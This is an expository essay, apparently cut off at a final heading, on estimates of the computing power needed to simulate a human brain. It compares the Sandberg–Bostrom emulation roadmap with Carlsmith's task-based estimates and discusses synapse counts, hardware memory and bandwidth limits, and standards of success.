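# The computational cost of simulating a human brain, and how much biological detail a person's behavior requires

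## The quantities an estimate is built from

The computational cost of simulating a human brain is the computing power a machine would need to run a software model of it, usually at the brain's own speed. The common unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second. Published estimates range from about 10^13 operations per second, which a single AI chip of 2026 exceeds, to about 10^43, more than 10^24 times what the leading supercomputer can do. The estimates differ mostly because they make different choices about what counts as success and how much biological detail the model must contain. Better measurements of the brain would narrow the range only a little.

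People have asked the question for different reasons, and the reasons affect the answer. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to forecast when machine intelligence would arrive. Each plotted the growth of computer power and looked for the year in which it would reach a figure for the brain. Both acknowledged that hardware is useless without the right software, though Moravec thought computer power determined the pace of progress. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original would. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and the reasons they gave for pursuing emulation range from testing theories in neuroscience to making backup copies of people.

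*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) returned to forecasting. Carlsmith wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and a colleague used his figures in work on the computing needed to train AI systems. He asked how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. A machine could meet that standard without resembling any particular person, and so fail Sandberg and Bostrom's completely. Estimating how much computing is enough therefore requires first choosing a standard of success and deciding how much of the biology to include in the model.

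### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday use. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the system's internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail.

They also give a formal version. Describe the brain as a state x that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and that produces outputs O through a function g:

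$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model of the brain has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its states can also be matched one to one with the brain's so that F and f are the same rule.

Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so any tiny initial difference between the model and the brain would grow until their behavior no longer matched. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker requirement, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then diverge from what the original brain did, but only in ways that the brain itself might have behaved.

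An estimate depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and the contents of memory but ignores the currents in the transistors, and the old programs run just the same. It is much harder to say which parts of a brain a model can ignore, and most of the disagreement about how much computation a simulation needs comes from this question.

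*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds too little information to determine the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

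### One signal through one neuron

A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, the branching fibers around the cell body, and sends signals out along a fiber called the axon. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is roughly 70 millivolts lower than the voltage outside. This difference is called the membrane voltage, and nearly everything an electrical model of the brain computes is a change in this voltage.

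When a signal from another cell reaches a synapse, the contact between two neurons, on a dendrite, transmitter molecules cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving membrane. Charged atoms flow through the channels and change the local voltage. An excitatory synapse raises the voltage, while an inhibitory one lowers it or brings it back toward rest. The change shrinks as it spreads toward the cell body, where it is often less than a millivolt, and it fades within tens of milliseconds. The cell's voltage has to rise by roughly 15 to 20 millivolts before the cell reacts, so a single input is rarely enough, and many have to arrive close together.

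If the voltage reaches the threshold, sodium channels near the start of the axon open and push it higher, which opens more of them. The voltage rises by about 100 millivolts and falls back within about a millisecond, a pulse called a spike. A stronger input makes the spike come earlier or produces several spikes, but it does not make them bigger. The spike travels down the axon to its endings, where calcium flows in and causes small packets of transmitter to empty into the next gap. Release is partly a matter of chance, so sometimes no packet empties. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event, the unit counted in many cost estimates.

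A simple model replaces the whole chain at each synapse, from the calcium to the voltage change in the next cell, with one number, the synaptic weight. The neuron then needs only one line of arithmetic per time step:

$$V(t+\Delta t) = V(t) + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,(V_{rest} - V(t)) + \sum_i w_i\, s_i(t)$$

Here V is the membrane voltage, τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to its resting value, w_i is the weight of synapse i, and s_i is 1 if a spike arrived there during the step and 0 if not. When V crosses the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. This model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, is a point neuron, meaning it has no spatial extent. Each synaptic event requires a single addition.

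The weight leaves out much of a synapse's behavior. In a real cell, the effect of an input depends on where along the dendrite it lands, what else is active nearby and how recently the synapse was last used. Activity also changes the synapse itself, sometimes for life. This plasticity is the presumed basis of learning. In neuromodulation, slower chemical signals alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Modelers can't simply take the missing numbers from laboratory animals. According to the 2025 review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, excitatory endings in layer 5 of the human temporal cortex hold larger stores of transmitter packets than researchers have reported in other species, so the reliability of a rat synapse may be a poor guide to that of a human one.

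### How many neurons, how many synapses

The usual figure for neurons is 86 billion. It comes from a 2009 study whose method was to turn brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stain the ones that carry a marker protein for neurons, and count a sample. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, went back to the data and found four brains, all from men, aged 50 to 71. Their mean was 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four data points the 95% confidence interval for the true average is

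$$86.1 \pm 3.182 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}}$$

or about 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and got a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch, and nobody has a good explanation. The men's brains were heavier on average, which might account for part of the gap, except that among the five women the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, has since defended the standard figure, pointing to how hard post-mortem human work is, while recommending some care in quoting it.

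The disagreement over the number of neurons hardly matters when estimating the computation needed to simulate a brain. The widest range, 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6, while estimates of the computation differ by factors of a trillion or more.

The differences between neurons matter more. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts only about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, and also counts about 84 billion other cells, mostly glia. Most of the remaining neurons are granule cells of the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a handful of inputs each. At the other extreme, *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* (2026) estimates that one large pyramidal neuron has about 26,000 excitatory synapses and 3,000 inhibitory ones, based on the length of its dendrites and the measured density of synapses along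 them.

The total number of synapses is less certain than the number of neurons. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. An average between 1,000 and 10,000 gives the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is correct only if the per-neuron figure includes both the synapses a cell receives and the ones it makes.

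The other way is to count synapses in a small block of tissue and scale up by volume. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometer in part of the human entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and cites 0.49 for a different cortical area. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 0.66 for its computer model. If the cortex has roughly 500 cubic centimeters of gray matter, these densities imply between 2 × 10^14 and 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex. The samples are small and the rest of the brain has more synapses, but this method suggests a total in the lower part of the customary range.

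An estimate also needs neurons' average firing rate, which is harder to establish than either count. The brain's power consumption is fairly well known. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts it at 15 to 25 watts, and most authors say 20.

### Operations, precision, memory and bandwidth

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, each stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s describes the computer that runs the model, and Carlsmith points out that using this unit does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

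A FLOP/s figure means little without knowing how many bits each number uses. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and saves storage, but it also makes rounding coarser, which can cause serious errors. In the standard 16-bit format, neighboring values around 70 are about 0.06 apart. If a program stores a membrane voltage of −70 millivolts in this format and adds 0.01, the result rounds back to −70. A simulation that uses small time steps can lose the same small input this way thousands of times. Programmers can rescale the numbers or store the voltages at higher precision than the weights, but someone has to check that the simulation still works correctly.

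Which machine looks adequate also depends on the precision. The table gives NVIDIA's ratings for one Rubin GPU, its current AI chip. The right-hand column gives the memory that 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic weights would fill.

| Bits per number | One Rubin GPU, FLOP/s | Memory for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 50 to 500 terabytes |
| 8 | 1.75 × 10^16 | 100 to 1,000 terabytes |
| 16 | 4 × 10^15 | 200 to 2,000 terabytes |
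| 32 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 400 to 4,000 terabytes |
| 64 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 800 to 8,000 terabytes |

The same chip is about a thousand times slower at the highest numerical precision than at the lowest. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at tasks. One Rubin chip reaches that speed at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit.

The chip could not hold the model, though. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, so at 8 bits per weight the weights would fill some 350 chips at the low count of synapses and 3,500 at the high one. Speed is also limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. Rubin's is 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes 15 milliseconds. A program that read every weight at every one-millisecond step would run at least fifteen times slower than the brain, no matter how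 fast the chip did arithmetic. At 16 bits the chip can do about 200 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but the point neuron above needs only one addition per weight, so most of the arithmetic units would be idle. Programs can avoid much of this reading by fetching a weight only when a spike arrives, but then the spikes have to travel between hundreds or thousands of chips, over links that are slower than the chips' own memory.

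Modelers have run into these limits in practice. Carlsmith notes that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early brain-scale simulation, reported that storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much storage, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the connections between processors, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains. Carlsmith deliberately assumes adequate memory and bandwidth in his estimates, and he warns readers against using them to pick out a computer that could do the job.

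The largest machines show the same gap between arithmetic and everything else. LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept the position in November. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its power draw as 42.2 megawatts, as much as about two million brains at 20 watts each. On the list's standard test, which uses dense, orderly arithmetic, it sustains 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits. It also ranks first on a second test, which mimics the data-heavy access patterns of real scientific programs, but there it reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one percent of its speed on the first test. A brain model that fetches scattered weights whenever spikes arrive probably has more in common with the second test.

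## Setting the standard: what counts as reproducing a person's behavior

Changing the standard of success can change one person's estimate by a factor of ten thousand or more. In 2005 Kurzweil scaled up from programs that did the work of small brain regions and estimated 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. For a simulation that captures an individual's personality, he allowed up to 10^19. Carlsmith, who collected these figures, notes that the higher one includes a thousand calculations for every synaptic event, to cover the ways inputs interact on a dendrite. The higher figure is an upper bound and the others are not, which somewhat exaggerates the gap, but Kurzweil did add the extra detail for the more demanding goal.

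### The roadmap's criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom number their success criteria from 1 to 6. The lowest ones cover an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. Criterion 3, the "functional brain emulation", is the first to require a running model, which must produce a good range of the brain's basic activity, such as slow-wave sleep or the waking state. An observer would record from the model as if through electrodes and compare the traces with a real brain's. This test involves no conversation, and people in a vegetative state also have periods of sleep and waking, so a model could probably meet the criterion without being able to converse.

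Criterion 4 requires the full range of behavior typical of humans and a full capacity to learn. To test this, an observer has to interact with the model, checking, for example, whether it can follow a story, recognize a face, take offense, or learn a new card game and remember the rules a month later. The model need not resemble any particular person.

Criterion 5, the "individual brain emulation", requires the emulation's activity to be more like the original brain's than like any other brain's. The emulation must also keep most of the original's memories and skills. With an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, someone familiar with it should be able to recognize it in the emulation. To judge the emulation of a person, an observer needs records of the original person and of other people for comparison. A crude model with a few dozen well-chosen quirks might meet the closest-match condition,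 because thirty-three independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, are enough to single out one person among eight billion. The requirement for memories and skills is much harder to meet.

Criterion 6a requires the model to fill a social role and be accepted in it, for instance by performing all the tasks of a normal human job. In the limiting case, it passes a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the person cannot tell whether the replies come from the person or the model. Sandberg and Bostrom group this criterion with two others, about consciousness and personal identity, and set all three aside as poorly understood and hard to test. They also say it isn't obvious how these three relate to the lower criteria. Meeting 6a needn't take more computation than meeting a lower criterion. An employer might be satisfied with software that has nothing brain-like in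 it and would fail criterion 3.

Under any of these criteria, the model should only have to stay within the range of what the original might have done. If someone chooses tea over coffee on 80 percent of mornings, the model should do so about as often, but not necessarily on the same mornings. Requiring it to match the original from moment to moment would not be sensible, because tiny differences could grow quickly. If a difference of one part in a million doubled every tenth of a second, it would be as large as the signal itself after two seconds. Such differences can also affect behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

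### Doing what a brain can do

Carlsmith's standard concerns what the human brain can do in general, rather than how a particular person behaves. He counts a computing speed as sufficient if, for any cognitive task the human brain can perform, a computer running at that speed could also perform it with the right software. A task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, often with a deadline. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week as well as an average referee would, and answering a new set of Putnam mathematics competition problems perfectly in six hours.

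The time limit matters because FLOP/s is a rate. A program that runs for an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations. On a machine a thousand times slower, it would produce the same code after six weeks and fail only because it missed the time limit. Sandberg and Bostrom, by contrast, allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original, so the FLOP/s requirement can be lower if the observer is willing to wait longer.

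People often ask for the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the human brain. Carlsmith finds four things they might mean and a difficulty with each.

| Possible meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method | Existing systems are poor evidence about the minimum |
| The FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way | Someone has to decide how brain-like, and a choice that yields one number is likely to be arbitrary |
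| The FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually create through training or engineering | The answer depends on which systems which methods could find |
| A rating based on some other analogy with manufactured computers | The analogy either reduces to "any method" or "brain-like", or raises new questions |

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why the minimum is hard to find. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across the local river and isn't sure there are enough bricks. Only one bridge crosses the river now. If it is brick, the builder can count the bricks. If it is steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. Either way, the builder may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but can't tell from the existing bridge whether a better design would need only 20,000. Carlsmith's estimates likewise concern how much computation is enough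 for the brain's tasks, and the true minimum could be far lower.

How much lower is a matter of opinion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain's design would be near the best possible, and we could learn something about the minimum compute required by studying the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

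Simulating a particular person may require more computation than simulating human behavior in general, because fewer designs would also reproduce that person's habits and quirks. However, a simpler model might still imitate them convincingly.

### A minute or a decade

Each standard also needs to specify how long the model must reproduce the person's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues treat time as a separate scale in their table of observable outputs, where a model's learning horizon runs from seconds through days to years. To take part in a one-minute conversation, a model has to keep track of what the other person just said, but most of its synapses could probably stay fixed. Over a week, it has to remember on Friday a quarrel it had on Monday. Over a decade, it has to learn a new job, change its mind about people, and grow and lose connections as it ages.

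Simulating a decade with the same model takes about five million times as many operations as simulating a minute, but the same FLOP/s. A model that is accurate enough for a minute probably won't be accurate enough for a decade, because errors too small to notice in a minute can build up. Synapses that strengthen by 1 percent too much each day would be nearly 38 times too strong after a year. A decade of behavior is also hard to check, because the observer must either wait ten years or run the model faster than real time in a simulated world, where there is no record of the original person's behavior for comparison.

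### The diary

Whether the language model that Zanichelli and colleagues imagine, trained on someone's diary, does well depends on the standard and on who applies it. A diarist who wrote 200 words a day for fifty years would produce about 18 million characters. English carries only about one bit of new information per character, according to a figure from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that Zheng and Meister (2024) use in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. The diary would then hold about 18 million bits, or a little over two megabytes. Zheng and Meister also calculate a generous upper limit of 3 × 10^10 bits on what a person could take in through the senses and remember, assuming the person memorized at a champion's pace for a hundred years without sleeping. That is more than 1,600 times the information in the diary.

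A stranger who chats with the model for ten minutes about the diarist's favorite subjects may notice nothing wrong, but a sister who asks about a childhood holiday they shared will notice that the model is making up its answer. The diary hardly matters under Carlsmith's standard, because any skill the model had at mathematics or programming would come from its other training. The model fails criterion 5 because it lacks most of the diarist's memories, and a faster computer could not recover those that left no trace in the text.

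New situations, like memories, are a problem for the model. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish behavior in these situations from behavior in ones like those in the training data. If the diarist never faced bankruptcy, the model can only predict her reaction from what she wrote about lesser troubles and from how other people behave, though the prediction might be good. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an emulation to do better in unfamiliar situations because it would contain a copy of whatever in her brain would have produced the reaction.

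### Ten bits per second

People produce information slowly even when they aren't keeping diaries. Zheng and Meister start with an expert typist, who manages 120 words a minute:

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Other activities have similar rates. Contestants who memorize strings of binary digits take in about 5 bits per second, and a champion who inspects a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in about 12. Speech in 17 languages averages 39 bits per second, which includes some redundancy. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A brain model may still need a lot of detail even if it only has to get ten bits right each second.

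One reason for doubt is that the figure already assumes a standard, because Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a key harder, blinking between keystrokes or twitching a muscle doesn't change the text, so none of it counts. But in a personalized Turing test held over video, a husband or wife might look for the blink and the twitch. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's argument close to airtight for conscious tasks, but he told The New York Times (2024) that the count omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

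Even where ten bits per second is the right figure, it puts no limit on the work behind those bits. Suppose someone multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a 600-digit number N. Start with 2, square it, divide by N and keep the remainder. Then square the remainder, and continue for a trillion rounds. Is the final remainder odd? In symbols, the question is whether

$$2^{2^{T}} \bmod N, \qquad T = 10^{12}$$

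is odd. The answer is a single bit. No publicly known method skips ahead without the two primes, so a machine that does a million squarings per second has to run for eleven and a half days. Doubling T doubles the work, and the answer is still one bit.

Everyday tasks can take a lot of computation even when their answers contain only a few bits. Carlsmith considers an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP to choose one of a thousand labels, which is about ten bits of information. Storing replies in advance instead of computing them would require an impossibly large table. At ten bits per second, a minute of listening delivers 600 bits, so the table would need an entry for each of 2^600 possible minutes, or more than 10^180 entries.

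Zheng and Meister present the slowness of behavior as a puzzle, not as an argument that a small model would do. They can't see why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce so few bits per second. Some of their evidence does favor small models. A simulated circuit of 2,000 integrate-and-fire neurons reproduced many of the results of decision-making experiments on macaques, and an early image-recognition network needed only 650,000 units, the equivalent of a few square millimeters of cortex. They speculate that the remaining neurons may handle the switching among the thousands of brief tasks that fill a day. If so, models of single tasks would leave out the part that takes the most computation. The low bit rate is a reason to look for programs that need little computation, and perhaps to expect some, but it doesn't establish how much computation a whole person would require.

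Human behavior conveys about ten bits per second, which limits what an observer can learn from it. Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits for the strength of each of 10^14 synapses, a total of 5 × 10^14 bits. At that rate, a person would need 1.6 million years to reveal that much. Many of those bits may make no difference to behavior, and Zheng and Meister consider the total a vast overestimate of what the brain needs to store. Even so, a great many synapse settings must be consistent with everything a person ever says or does. Emulation requires the internal steps to be right, so researchers have to check those steps inside the brain.

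### How much of the body

A conversational test leaves out most of what an animal can do. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) propose an "embodied Turing test" to cover the rest. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation in a virtual world, passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They suggest starting with worms and working up through flies, fish, rodents and primates, comparing each model with recordings of how the real animals move and behave. They judged that no AI system was then close to passing.

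Their aim was better AI, and their test doesn't restrict what happens inside the model. It resembles criterion 4, since the beaver doesn't have to be any particular beaver, but it puts more emphasis on movement. For estimating computation, the test matters mainly because it includes the output that the typing figure leaves out, which may be considerable. *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* reports that activity in the bats' motor cortex varied in several times as many independent ways as earlier studies had found in animals doing constrained laboratory tasks.

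A simulated body's movements can also mislead people about whether a brain has been reproduced. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual fly, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that they had uploaded a fruit fly. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described a work in progress. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome, the map of connections between its neurons, could also drive a digital fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the skill presumably came from the training rather than the worm's wiring. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, responded to the fly claim by calling for agreed success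 criteria and ways to validate them. The year before, Zanichelli and colleagues had called the lack of standard evaluation criteria a major problem for the field.

Neuroscientists also wanted to know how the Eon model could move its legs. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the model seemed to have no counterpart of the spinal cord. This matters because much of the control of movement happens outside the brain. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, shows local circuits that help control behavior from within the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*).

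Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behavior requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it. Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of any task that also needs a body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the question open, but point out that a model must receive bodily signals such as hormones as well as light and sound. How much of the body to include depends on what the observer will observe. For typed conversation, a program that turns text into sensory signals and motor signals into keystrokes may be enough. A phone call also requires simulating the voice and breathing, and a walk across a room also requires simulating muscles, balance and the spinal cord.

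Simulating the spinal cord as well would add little computation, since it has roughly 200 million neurons, about a quarter of one percent of the number in the brain. Getting their wiring right would be harder, because a scan of the brain alone would not include it.

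## Choosing a level of detail: the 2008 roadmap and its prices

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing resources a brain model would need at eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. They adapted the list from one the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. The table gives their figures, including their question marks, for a single human brain running in real time, without a body or surroundings.

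| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | FLOP per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s as printed | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it | 100 to 1,000? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | ? | ? | ? | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
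| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
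| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins have joined together | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | About 10^26 atoms, or fewer molecules | Quantum bits | 10^13 to 10^20 | ? | ? |

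The first two levels would probably need the least computing, but nobody knows how to write the programs. A level 1 model of a person would require a theory of how the mind works. A level 10 model would mostly require mechanics, which physicists understand well, along with the position of every molecule in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as a general tradeoff in which finer models require less understanding but more computing and far more data, though each piece of data is simpler.

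### Working through levels 4 and 5

Level 5 is a compartment model, which divides each neuron into connected segments with their own voltages and ion channels. The roadmap assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, or roughly one compartment per synapse. Ion channels can open within a tenth of a millisecond, so the program takes 10,000 steps per second:

$$10^{15}\ \text{compartments} \times 10^{3}\ \text{FLOP} \times 10^{4}\ \text{steps per second} = 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

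The middle factor, 10^3, is close to a figure the roadmap takes from Izhikevich. In 2004 he estimated that the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic set of equations for how ion channels produce a spike, needs about 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The roadmap's table also labels its 10^3 as operations per millisecond, but multiplies it by 10,000 steps per second. If the label is taken literally, the multiplier should be 1,000, the number of milliseconds in a second, and the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

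For level 4, the printed factors are 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second:

$$10^{15} \times 10 \times 10^{3} = 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The table gives 10^18. Carlsmith noted this in an endnote, where he also said the estimates seemed very rough to him. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary of published estimates, nevertheless repeats 10^18 as the compute required for one of the three levels that the workshop participants found most plausible.

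Each discrepancy is only a factor of ten in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude, but the two are in opposite directions. In the table as printed, level 5 requires 10,000 times as much computation as level 4. With level 4 corrected and level 5 calculated per millisecond, it requires 100 times as much, which is the ratio of 1,000 operations to 10, because both levels have 10^15 things to update. The smaller factor is probably the better one for deciding whether dendrites are worth modeling.

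Synapses account for nearly all of the computation at level 4. Updating 10^11 neurons alone, at ten operations per millisecond each, would take only 10^15 FLOP/s. The roadmap counts operations for every connection at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived, and its figure of 10^15 connections is at the top of the usual range.

Sandberg and Bostrom had reason not to worry about such things. They wanted to forecast when computers would be fast enough to simulate a human brain, and they expected a tenfold increase in the required computing power to delay that by only about five years.

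### Why the cost jumps

A simulation needs more computation when it tracks more things, uses more variables for each, or takes shorter time steps. From level 5 to level 6, most of the increase comes from the added variables, since each compartment now needs the concentrations of about a hundred small molecules. The number of compartments in the table also rises from 10^15 to 10^16, without explanation. Level 5 has 10^16 state variables, ten per compartment, so that figure may have been copied into the level 6 compartment count by mistake.

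The largest jump, a factor of 10^13, comes between levels 9 and 10 and brings the estimate to 10^43, the top of the published range. Tracking single molecules multiplies the number of entities by 10^4. The other factor of 10^9 comes from the shorter time step, because atoms within a molecule vibrate so quickly that the program has to take about 10^15 steps to cover one second.

The compute estimates for levels 6 to 8 look too high for a different reason. The table updates every concentration 10,000 times per second, but Sandberg and Bostrom write elsewhere that gene expression takes minutes to hours and could use longer time steps than the neurons do. If a program could update all 10^19 of level 7's concentrations just once per second, the chemistry would take 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^26, no more than the table's figure for level 5. The real saving would be smaller because some chemical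 processes in neurons take less than a millisecond, but the compute needed to include proteins still depends heavily on how often the program has to update them.

Memory, by contrast, hardly changes between levels 4 and 5, because a connection takes eight bytes and a compartment takes ten. Both figures are probably too low. The table allows one byte per variable, which can hold 256 values. Over the 100-millivolt height of a spike, those values are 0.4 millivolts apart, which is too coarse to add up many small inputs. The roadmap suggests that precision finer than the brain's electrical noise is unnecessary, and it puts the background noise in recordings at tens of microvolts. Resolving that noise would take 12 or 13 bits. The ten bytes at level 5 also leave no room for a record of which neurons are connected, which takes up half the bytes at level 4.

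The eleven levels mostly rank the detail inside neurons, so they leave out some possible additions, such as glia and the fluid between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modeling glia as finely as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold but computing much less, because glial calcium signals last for seconds. A model might also have to divide the fluid between cells into small cubes. The roadmap gives two counts for cubes 10 micrometers wide, 1.4 × 10^12 and 1.4 × 10^18, and the first is correct for a brain of 1.4 liters.

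### Scale separation

A model can leave out the small parts of a system only if modelers can predict the system's large-scale behavior without tracking the smaller scale, a property called scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. Physicists can predict how the laser's modes (its patterns of light) grow and decay, using equations that include only the modes.

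Their second example is the computer. An emulator can ignore its electric currents because engineers design the circuits to correct small errors. If a voltage that stands for 1 comes out slightly low, the next logic gate still treats it as a 1 and outputs a 1 at the proper voltage, so errors don't accumulate.

The roadmap uses turbulence as its example of a system without scale separation. A turbulent fluid has eddies of every size, each affecting the others, so there is no gap between scales below which a simulation could leave out detail. According to the roadmap, predicting the large-scale flow therefore requires simulating the entire small scale.

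Neurons resemble both the computer and the fluid. Because spikes are all about the same size, they erase small differences, much as a logic gate does. But near the threshold, a tiny difference decides whether the neuron spikes. It isn't obvious from this which effect dominates in a whole brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the break might come. At the synapse, a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. At a lower level, a model might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think the break is less likely to come above the neuron, where a model would need only the activity of minicolumns (small vertical groups of cortical neurons). A model could also simulate individual atoms, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

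They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable break exists. Events at the smaller scale would keep affecting the larger one, so a model at any one scale could not reproduce the brain's internal steps. This seems right for emulation as they define it, but it does not rule out a useful model. Engineers predict the average drag on a wing without following the smallest eddies, using approximations tuned to experiments. They can't predict where a given eddy will be a minute later, but they rarely need to. A brain model with tuned approximations in place of the missing details might likewise stay within the original brain's range of behavior, though it would be closer to a simulation than an emulation.

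The roadmap proposes experiments to find out how much detail is needed. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could of a small part of a nervous system, then remove details until the behavior they cared about changed. The simplified model would have to do the same computation as the original, but it wouldn't have to predict every spike.

### What else has to be true

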